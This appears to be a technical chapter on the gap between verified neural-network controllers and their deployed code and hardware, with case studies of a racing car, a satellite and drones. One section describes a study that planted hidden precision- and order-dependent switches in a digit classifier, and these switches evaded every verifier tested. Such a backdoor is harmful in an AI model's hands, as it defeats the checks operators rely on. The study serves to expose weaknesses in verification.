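Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft applies only if the aircraft's software rounds the state as the proof assumes. Every verified controller has a version of this problem. A verifier usually analyses a function of exact real numbers, while the machine runs a program that only approximates this function. The two can differ in several ways:

| Source of the difference | Example |
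|---|---|
| Number format | A 32-bit number keeps about seven decimal digits |
| Order of summation | Adding the same numbers in another order gives a different total |
| Compiler and libraries | A compiler merges a multiplication and an addition, which then round once instead of twice |
| Quantised weights | An engineer stores the weights as 8-bit integers to save memory |
| Input scaling | The code converts metres to the network's range of 0 to 1 |
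| Missed deadlines | A command arrives late, so the motor keeps following the old one |

### Rounded and late commands

Suppose the motor in the two-neuron loop accepts commands only in steps of 0.1. Rounding changes each command by at most 0.05, so it acts as a disturbance with d = 0.05, and the state settles within 1.25d = 0.0625 of zero. A run that starts at 1 continues like this:

0.2, 0.04, 0.048, 0.058, −0.031, −0.037, −0.044, −0.053, 0.036, …

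Within 0.05 of zero, the command rounds to zero and the state grows by 20% a step. Beyond 0.05, a command of 0.1 pushes the state to the other side of zero. This run never gets closer to zero than 0.028. The claims that x tends to 0 and that it gets within 0.01 in three steps are therefore true for the exact loop but false for the rounded one. The claim that x stays between −1 and 1 still holds, because it is true under disturbances of up to 0.8.

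The error shrinks in proportion to the step size. An 8-bit command between −1 and 1 has steps of about 0.008, which keeps the state within 0.005 of zero in the long run.

Rounding the weights, by contrast, can cause an error that shrinks along with the state. If rounding changes the command from −x to −0.9x, the next state is 0.3x, so the state still tends to zero. Rounding a bias is more like a constant push, since it can shift the command even at the target.

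A late command can do more damage than rounding. From x = 1, the command −1 takes the state to 0.2. If the next command doesn't arrive in time, the loop applies −1 again and the state moves to −0.76. A second miss in a row takes it to −1.91. Isolated misses never push the state outside ±1, but two in a row can, so a proof needs an explicit limit on consecutive misses.

### Same weights, different answers

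Neural network code commonly uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but only even numbers just above that. Computing

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

from left to right therefore gives 0. It gives 1 if the program subtracts before adding the 1, or if it uses 64-bit numbers.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide faults that appear only in some computing environments. To a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, they added a neuron whose output depends on the precision or on the order of addition. Other added neurons used this output to change the network's answer, which cut accuracy to 0.11%. One of these networks failed when a GPU processed one image at a time but worked normally when the same GPU processed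 ten at a time.

They then gave the networks to eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN. For the order switches, they also ran the networks in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor and number of images per batch.

| Hidden switch | Verifiers that missed it | Environments where it changed the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8 of 8 | Those with the targeted precision |
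| Order, easiest to detect | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Order, harder | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Order, hardest | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The verifiers can miss a switch even if they contain no bugs. A sound verifier ensures that its own rounding never excludes the exact result. For the sum above, the exact result is 1, so a bound that contains only 1 is correct, but the 32-bit program returns 0. Making the verifier more precise doesn't help, because it would still bound the exact result. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating point. Before relying on such a label, an engineer should find out whether it refers to the exact function or to the program.

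Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives bounds that contain the program's output if it uses the program's number format, rounding rules and order of addition. The order is easier to match for small controllers, because a single-threaded program on a microcontroller normally adds in the same order every time, as long as the compiler settings don't permit reordering. A GPU may divide a sum among parallel units in ways that change with the batch size.

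Ordinary controllers are unlikely to contain such a switch by accident. When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × 2^(−24) × (sum of their magnitudes)

For the switch, this bound is 4, and the actual error is 1. If a neuron has 25 inputs, and the magnitudes of its weighted inputs and bias add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.000015, including the rounding of the products. A neuron with huge weights that cancel would have a huge bound. An engineer can compute such bounds for every neuron, carry them through the later layers and add the result to the model as a disturbance.

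Some networks choose between advisories by comparing scores. Where two scores almost tie, a tiny rounding error can change the choice, so the proof has to allow both advisories there.

### Verifying the program itself

General-purpose software verifiers can analyse C code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such tools can find. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as its input grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for 15 but 0.93749994 for 15.000003, so the program violates a requirement that the exact function meets.

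Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs whose correct verdicts they knew in advance. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the average tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%.

| Type of program | Size | Correct, average tool | Wrong, average tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network layer | 2–10 numbers | 42% | 4% |
| Single activation function | 1 function | 25% | 16% |
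| Networks with limited sensitivity to inputs | 2 layers of 4–24 neurons | 9.8% | 0% |
| Controllers from reinforcement learning | 2 layers of 64–256 neurons | 3% | 0% |

The last row includes a cart and pole and a docking spacecraft, with networks about as large as those in the closed-loop competition. CBMC solved 80 of these 296 cases, and no other tool solved any. Of the tools that made no errors, ESBMC gave the most correct verdicts. In the third row, it proved safety only for networks with layers of four neurons, and all its verdicts on larger networks were counterexamples. Software verifiers are therefore not yet a practical way to prove most controllers safe.

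The same study suggests that rounding rarely changes a verdict on an ordinary network. Manino and colleagues translated 208 VNN-COMP questions with known counterexamples into C, and the violation also occurred in 206 of the resulting programs. These results are weaker evidence about requirements that hold only by a tiny margin.

Controllers with ReLU activations are easier to analyse at the code level because they need only multiplication, addition and comparison. Code that computes functions such as tanh calls a mathematics library, and the C language doesn't fully specify how these functions round. Manino and colleagues found that supplying the source code of one such library eliminated almost all the wrong verdicts that CBMC and another tool, Pinaka, gave on programs that use it.

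Integer arithmetic avoids the ordering problem because integers have the same sum in any order, unless the total is too large for the format. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point networks, which use integer arithmetic, as a possible route to sound verification of deployed code, since their rounding error has a fixed limit. Overflow needs a separate proof. An 8-bit integer that should reach 128 typically wraps around to −128, which reverses the command. A verifier's neuron ranges can rule out overflow once the engineer adds an allowance for rounding.

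For very small controllers, engineers can skip the analysis and run the compiled code on every possible input. Two 12-bit sensors have 16.8 million combinations of readings. Running the pendulum network on all of them takes about 12 billion multiplications, which a desktop computer can do in less than a minute. The result is an exact table of the program's commands, provided the target processor rounds the same way as the desktop. The closed-loop proof can use this table in place of the network, much as Bak and Tran's search uses one run per grid cell. Each additional 12-bit sensor multiplies the work by 4,096.

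Proofs about ordinary software, such as the code around a network, are also becoming practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors for specified test programs with inputs under 64 MB. They do not show that code computes the right command.

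### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs and can have bugs of their own. In the tests by Manino and colleagues, three tools reported violations that did not exist. A fourth, PeSCo, made the more dangerous mistake of declaring unsafe programs safe, in ten of its 59 definite verdicts. ESBMC, which made no errors in those tests, had a faulty proof algorithm in its 2022 and 2023 versions. Its developers, who include Manino and colleagues, discovered the fault only after releasing the first version of their test set. Fixing such problems reduced ESBMC's wrong verdicts from 295 to zero.

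Most competition questions have no known answer, so organisers can detect a false "verified" only if another tool finds a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that some tools gave network outputs that differed from the standard runtime program's, or gave none, so the organisers relied only on the inputs.

Agreement between tools is good protection against programming errors. If two tools each wrongly prove 1% of false statements and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.01%. But their errors are not independent if the tools share a method, a file reader or an assumption. All eight verifiers missed the precision switch, so agreement among them would not have protected against it.

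Numerical errors can also occur inside the verifier. Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes such errors in a verifier's optimisation solver. When Szász and colleagues retested it, three of the eight tools missed the planted fault.

An engineer can plant a counterexample too. Adding

100 ReLU(x − 0.49) − 200 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 100 ReLU(x − 0.51)

to the command of the two-neuron network creates a spike of height 1 at x = 0.5 and changes nothing below 0.49 or above 0.51. From 0.5, the next state is then 1.1 instead of 0.1. Any tool that still proves that x stays between −1 and 1 has a bug, or the engineer has given it the wrong problem.

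### Certificates and proof assistants

A verifier can also supply a proof certificate, which is evidence that a much smaller program can check. To prove that the next state of the two-neuron loop never exceeds 0.5, the certificate only needs to contain the slope α = 0.7. The verifier may have taken many gradient steps to find this value, but the checker computes the bound only once. If a bug changed the slope to 0.9, the checker would get a bound of 0.7, which is above 0.5, and reject the certificate. Users then have to trust the checker but not the verifier. For a proof with splitting, the checker also has to confirm that the boxes cover the whole region.

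Proof assistants such as Lean take this approach further by checking every logical step in a small core program called the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks inside Lean, so that the program, its derivatives and the proofs all refer to the same object. Lean can also check certificates from outside tools. On 30 questions about digit classifiers, the bounds computed in Lean gave proofs for six, while an outside version of α-CROWN gave proofs for 13. The check of those six used the computer's built-in floating-point arithmetic for speed. Lean's kernel can't reason about that arithmetic, so the check assumes the arithmetic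 is correct.

TorchLean also includes a bit-exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is very slow. When George and colleagues used it for one step of counterexample-guided training on a controller and its Lyapunov function, the step took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. But training doesn't need that level of trust, and checking a finished certificate can be fast. For a simple linear classifier, checking took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per image. The proofs don't cover code that runs on a GPU.

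*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest networks anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. That is too few for most image networks but enough for many controllers in the closed-loop competition.

### From metres to normalised inputs

Engineers write requirements in metres and seconds, but many networks expect inputs scaled to a range such as 0 to 1. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting proofs on the two sides the embedding gap. Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. Position sensors are wrong by at most 0.25 metres, and the wind changes by at most 1 per step. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the centre of the road, and returns a change c in sideways velocity. The car stays on the road if, for all readings between −3.25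 and 3.25,

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25

To see why, suppose the sensors are exact and c = y − 2x. At each step, the position changes by the velocity plus the wind. The command then sets the velocity to minus the current position minus the current wind. At the next step, the position and the old wind cancel, so the car is off centre only by the change in the wind, which is at most 1. The network's deviation from this command adds less than 1.25, and the sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The total is less than 3, half the width of the road.

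The network, however, receives a = (x + 4)/8 and b = (y + 4)/8. The verifier therefore needs the condition

|c + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25

for a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625. As with other scaling mistakes, the verifier cannot detect an error in this conversion. The limits also add up to exactly 3, so there is no room for rounding. Proving the condition with 1.249 instead of 1.25 would leave 0.001 for the difference between the network and its code.

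The usual file formats do little to prevent such mistakes. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that neither ONNX, the common format for networks, nor VNN-LIB, the one for requirements, has a formally defined meaning. A VNN-LIB file also describes violations of a requirement, so the engineer has to negate the requirement by hand. A robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics can take thousands of lines in VNN-LIB. A working group is developing a version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

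Two specification languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, let engineers write the requirement once, at a higher level. In Vehicle, the engineer writes the car's condition in metres, along with the scaling formula. Vehicle then translates the condition for training, for the network verifier and for Agda, the proof assistant in which Daggitt and colleagues proved that the condition keeps the car on the road. It also checks that array sizes match. CAISAR supports more verifiers and can combine several on one problem, but its type system can't express array sizes. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, both languages can handle requirements that involve more than one network, which VNN-LIB cannot.

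Neither language guarantees that the machine uses the scaling formula in the specification. Engineers can check whether it does by feeding known readings to the deployed code. In the car example, a reading of 0 metres has to reach the network as 0.5, and a reading of 4 metres as 1.

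## Putting a verified controller on a real machine

A closed-loop proof applies to a machine only if the machine never does anything that the model rules out. Nobody can prove this about motors and batteries, so engineers measure how far the machine departs from the model, widen the model until it covers the measurements, and prove the requirement again. The claim that the wider model also covers situations they did not measure is statistical.

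### From prediction errors to a new bound

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the machine and record the state, the command and the next state in every control period.
2. Enter each recorded state and command into the model and compute the next state it predicts.
3. Subtract the prediction from the measured next state. The difference is the one-step prediction error.
4. Choose a disturbance bound that covers all the errors, with a margin.
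5. Repeat the proof with this bound.

Suppose the machine in the two-neuron loop follows next state = 1.25x + 0.9u, because it grows a little faster than modelled and its motor is a little weak. With u = −x, the model predicts 0.2x but the machine moves to 0.35x. The error is 0.15x, which is at most 0.15 in size for x between −1 and 1. The proof that x stays in this range tolerates disturbances of up to 0.8, so it still holds. The settling claim becomes weaker, because a constant error bound of 0.15 guarantees only that the state ends up within 0.19 of zero, although this machine does settle at zero.

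A bound that shrinks with the state avoids this loss. If the error never exceeds 0.15|x|, the next state is at most 0.35|x| in size, and the loop provably settles. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses an error bound that varies with both state and command. That bound covers the gap between the model and a detailed simulator, so engineers still have to measure the difference between the simulator and the machine.

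The command matters because the error in this example is 0.05x − 0.1u. If an engineer retrains the network to return −2x, the error at x = 1 rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The old measurements don't cover the new network unless they included commands as large as the ones it returns.

A very large error suggests that the model lacks a state variable. If every command takes effect one step late, the prediction error is the difference between the current and the previous state, which can be as large as 2. It is impossible to prove that x stays between −1 and 1 under a disturbance that large. The engineer should add the delay to the model instead of enlarging the bound.

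### Conformance and confidence

A model conforms to a machine if it allows everything the machine does. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three degrees:

- Reachset conformance requires every output of the machine to lie in the model's reachable set for that moment.
- Trace conformance also requires the model to be able to reproduce each sequence of outputs as a whole.
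- Simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the sequence of states too. The five steps above check this kind.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to the real machine. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it for that purpose.

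Engineers who test the plant separately from the network need trace or simulation conformance, because the reachset test can miss differences that matter in a feedback loop. Suppose a model allows a pendulum to be at angle a for two steps or at −a for two steps. The model's reachable set contains both angles at both steps, so a machine that jumps from a to −a passes the reachset test, although the model cannot produce the jump. A network's commands depend on the order of its measurements, so the jump may lead to commands that the proof does not cover. Engineers can also test the whole loop with the network running.

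The method of Lützow and colleagues keeps the engineer's equations and adds unknowns to the starting state, the inputs, the state equations and the measurements. A linear program then finds sizes for these unknowns that cover every measured run while keeping the reachable sets small. If the method adjusts p sizes and uses n measured runs, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least

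1 − p/(n + 1)

For a pendulum with five sizes, 500 runs guarantee at least 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%. Guaranteeing 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. Lützow and colleagues checked the theory on a simulated pendulum 5% longer than the modelled one. They repeated the identification 2,400 times, and coverage fell below the bound for 99% confidence five times, while the theory allows about 24 such cases.

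These percentages refer to short runs, which in the pendulum experiments last ten steps of 0.05 seconds, or half a second. If each half-second had an independent 95% chance of staying within the model, only 36% of ten-second runs would do so throughout. Raising that share to 99% would take about 10,000 measured runs by the formula above. Once a run leaves the model, the proof no longer covers it, though the machine won't necessarily fail.

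The guarantee also assumes that the measured runs are sampled independently from the conditions the machine will meet in later use. If engineers choose unusually vigorous test manoeuvres, the percentage applies to manoeuvres of that kind. It does not cover a worn bearing or a cold battery if all the tests used a new machine in a warm room.

### A verified racing car that crashed

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, compared proofs with the behaviour of a real machine, a scaled-down racing car that drives at up to 2.4 metres per second through a hallway with right-angled turns. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to the walls in many directions, and a network with two hidden layers computes a steering angle from these distances ten times a second.

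The model contained equations for the car and a formula for the length of each laser ray, given the car's position and the surrounding walls. The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip. The verification tool, Verisig, split this strip into pieces as narrow as 0.1 centimetres. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time. The car and scanner model took most of the rest, because a ray that might hit either of two walls creates a separate case. Verisig could handle about 40 rays, while the real scanner has 1,081.

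The researchers trained 12 networks that used 21 rays, and Verisig completed the proof for seven. They then tested each network ten times in the real hallway and ten more times after covering most of the reflective surfaces.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with the DDPG algorithm | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
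| 6 trained with the TD3 algorithm | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

Reflections caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction, and the network steers towards a gap that isn't there. The theorem assumed that every ray returns the distance to a wall, so it did not apply to these runs. Removing five rays near the turn in simulation produced the same kinds of crash. The researchers could not train a network that coped with such faults.

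Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the laser model is accurate. But verified and unverified networks did equally well in the covered hallway, so their counts don't show that the proof made a difference. In the unchanged hallway, the training algorithm mattered far more. Two verified DDPG networks had only zero and two safe runs out of ten. Verisig had needed narrower pieces to verify these two than it needed for the verified TD3 networks, which suggested that small changes in their inputs had large effects. Difficulty in verifying a network can therefore be a useful warning even when the proof succeeds.

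### Tests on drones and spacecraft in 2025 and 2026

None of the controllers in the table below had a closed-loop proof for the machine it ran on.

| Machine | Evidence or protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| InnoCube satellite | Simulation; guarded at run time | Pointed to within 1 degree |
| Quadrotor, network alone | Statistical test in simulation | Completed its course |
| Quadrotor, network plus linear controller | Statistical test in simulation | Crashed |
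| Robot pushing a T-shaped object | Reachable sets for a learned model, computed during planning | Succeeded in the published run |
| Astrobee robot on the International Space Station | Simulation and ground tests | Undocked, slightly short of its 0.5 m target |

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe the satellite test as the first successful in-orbit test of an AI-based attitude controller. A network with three layers of 64 neurons sets the torques of three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning the other way. On 30 October 2025, the controller took 114 seconds to bring the error on every axis below 1 degree. A retrained version took between 44 and 96 seconds in a later series of seven manoeuvres. The satellite estimated its orientation from gyroscopes alone, so these figures do not show how accurately it pointed relative to the stars.

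The hardware differed from the simulation. After being switched on, a wheel could take up to 20 seconds, or 20 control periods, to respond to commands. Wheels also stuck near zero speed, and one speed reading jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm). The network recovered each time. A proof that assumed the wheels respond immediately would not have covered these manoeuvres.

The quadrotor tests show how simulation can lead to choosing the wrong controller. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two layers of 2 to 32 neurons. Each had to pass a statistical test in simulation, showing with 99% confidence that at most 1% of random scenarios fail. For a fixed controller, 459 independent runs without a failure would be enough. One design used only a network, and the other added the network's output to that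 of a linear controller with its own mathematical certificate.

The combined design did better in simulation but crashed on the real quadrotor at both control frequencies, 50 and 100 times a second. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, whose design relied on an inaccurate model. The simulations included random noise with an average of zero, which cannot represent an error that is always in the same direction.

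*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) presents the underlying method and suggests that the size of the statistically verified region indicates a controller's quality before deployment. The later quadrotor test casts doubt on this, because the combined designs had the larger regions on average. The region reportedly grew 6-fold for the cart and pole and 224-fold for the quadrotor, but if these are volumes in 4 and 12 dimensions, both regions became only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction.

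Small networks make a proof's timing assumption easier to meet. On a cheap microcontroller, the networks of Cao and colleagues took 10 to 259 microseconds to compute each command, and each network's time varied by less than 25 nanoseconds. A proof can include such a delay as a constant.

The pushing robot comes closest to using proofs during operation. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute reachable sets each time the robot revises its plan, and penalise plans whose sets are large. The sets are sound for a neural network that has learned how the object moves, but they may not contain the real object if the network's prediction error is too large.

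Researchers first confirmed on the ground that the flight computer of Astrobee, a free-flying robot, could run the network. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025) describes a test in which the network alone commanded a move of 0.3 metres. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) reports that the flight on the station fell short, but within the accepted margin.

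### Proofs with a camera or laser in the loop

A proof needs a mathematical description of what the sensor outputs in each state. For a camera, the description would have to cover lighting, dirt and every object in view, so researchers replace the sensor with something simpler.

| Replacement | What the proof covers | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| A network that generates images | All images it can generate | Real images resemble them |
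| A formula for each laser ray | Known walls | Every ray returns |
| True state plus a bounded error | Any estimator that respects the bound | The bound holds in use |

The last option is the most general. Lin and colleagues, who used it for their taxiing aircraft, argue that it loses no generality because the bound can always be made large enough to contain every error that occurs in use. But nobody can list every image in advance, and a very large bound makes the proof fail. For example, the two-neuron loop stays between −1 and 1 with sensor errors of up to 0.8, but a camera network that mistakes 1 for −1 makes an error of 2.

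Missing readings are better described by their duration than by the size of the error. Suppose the sensor in the two-neuron loop returns zero when it fails. The command is then zero and the state grows by 20% a step. After one good reading, the state is within 0.2 of zero, and eight failures in a row take it to at most 0.86. A ninth could take it past 1. The loop is safe if the first reading is good and no more than eight consecutive readings fail. A counter can check this while the machine runs.

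Sensor faults are rarely independent. A shiny door deflects the racing car's laser every time the car passes it, so a fault rate averaged over the whole track is a poor estimate of the risk at that door. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore treats the car's laser errors as adversarial noise.

### Monitors

A runtime monitor checks whether the assumptions of the proof still hold. For the modified two-neuron machine, it could compare each new state with the prediction 1.2x + u and raise an alarm if they differ by more than 0.15. The monitor detects a disturbance only after it has moved the machine, so the alarm threshold should be well below the largest disturbance for which the proof guarantees that x stays between −1 and 1, which is 0.8 here. A push of 0.5 then triggers the alarm while x is still in range.

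A different kind of monitor uses the ModelPlex formula to check each command before the motor receives it. The formula is correct by construction for the modelled plant, but someone still has to show that the monitor's code implements it, runs on time and receives correct measurements. If the racing car's monitor used the same laser as the network, it would receive the same false reading of a gap.

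Farrell and colleagues describe monitors that detected deliberately introduced faults on a physical testbed for grasping space debris. The hardware tests also revealed problems with requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation.

### Backup controllers

A monitor is useful only if a safe response exists. If that response is a backup controller, it needs its own proof that identifies the states from which it keeps the machine safe. The switch must happen while the machine is still in one of these states, so the proof must also account for the time needed to detect the problem and change over.

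In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s needs a gap of 42.8 metres if its controller can accelerate for another 0.1 seconds. If detecting a fault and switching to the brakes takes another half-second, the required gap grows to 57.3 metres. Teuber and colleagues suggest using their lists of unsafe regions to build backup controllers, since the lists show where the network needs replacing.

The satellite has what Djebko and colleagues call a "safety cage", which limits wheel torque and speed, while an independent module compares the satellite's data with preset rules. If the satellite exceeds a limit, such as a rotation of 20 degrees per second, the module disables the network and stops sending commands. After a while it also turns off the wheels. Even doing nothing can be hazardous, because a tumbling satellite may run out of power, but this one has solar panels on all its long sides, which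 keep it powered as it tumbles.

But when a wheel stops, it passes its spin to the satellite. The wheel for the long axis may turn at up to 700 rpm. With the inertias that Djebko and colleagues publish, stopping it from that speed would make a satellite at rest rotate at about 24 degrees per second, which is above the limit. The researchers list powering off spinning wheels as a hazard. A proof of the safety cage would have to include this step.

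Switching can also make a loop unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Suppose the state has two numbers, p and q. Controller A takes (p, q) to (2q, 0), and controller B takes it to (0, 2p). Either one alone brings every state to zero within two steps. If they alternate, starting with B, (1, 0) goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on. A common remedy is to stay with the backup until the state is in a set from which the main controller is proved safe. On the satellite, an operator has to reset the system, which prevents rapid switching.

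### Safety filters

A filter changes an unsafe command to a nearby safe one and leaves safe commands unchanged. In the two-neuron loop, a filter that enforces the control envelope −1 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.2x can make the network with tripled weights safe. At x = 1, this network returns −3, and the filter changes it to −2.2. The state then stays between −1 and 1, although it never settles. This envelope does not allow for disturbances, so if there are disturbances of at most d, both limits have to move inwards by d.

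A filter fails if no safe command is available. In the loop with commands capped at ±0.1, a run from x = 0.6 eventually passes 1 whatever the controller does. The filter still accepts the network's first eight commands, all −0.1, because each keeps the next state below 1. The state is then 0.93, and staying below 1 would take a command of −0.116, which the motor can't deliver. The filter should have used the smaller safe range from −0.5 to 0.5. Its proof must therefore show that from every state the filter allows, the motor can apply a command that leads to another allowed state.

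Learned filters can fail far more often. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) tested a filter, based on a neural barrier function, that was meant to override unsafe commands to a simple vehicle. Only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

### How a proof counts in approval

Developers of safety-related machines usually present a safety case, a structured argument that they have controlled the known hazards. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a mine-inspection drone, whose developers combined hazard analysis, safety requirements, an analysis of linked failures, and tests. A proof can support individual claims in a safety case.

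In aviation, proofs can already count as evidence when ordinary software is certified. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some tests. The applicant must justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold, and must still run some tests on the target computer.

Rules for neural networks are more recent. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not reinforcement learning, which produced several of the controllers above. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983 / ED-324, a development process for aircraft and ground systems that contain machine learning. Its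 drafts concentrate on networks that are trained by supervised learning and do not change after training. A network trained to imitate a model predictive controller fits this description better than one trained by reinforcement learning.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a reflective wall misleading a car. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI. A closed-loop proof is not sufficient for approval under any of these documents.

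The braking car illustrates how the evidence could be divided:

| Claim in the safety case | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Every permitted command leaves room to stop | Proof of the control envelope |
| The network returns only permitted commands | Network verification |
| The compiled code returns the same commands, within a tolerance | Rounding analysis and tests on the target computer |
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Measurements on worn brakes and wet roads |
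| The distance sensor stays within its error bound | Field data and a runtime monitor |
| The backup takes over in time | Timing analysis and deliberate fault tests |
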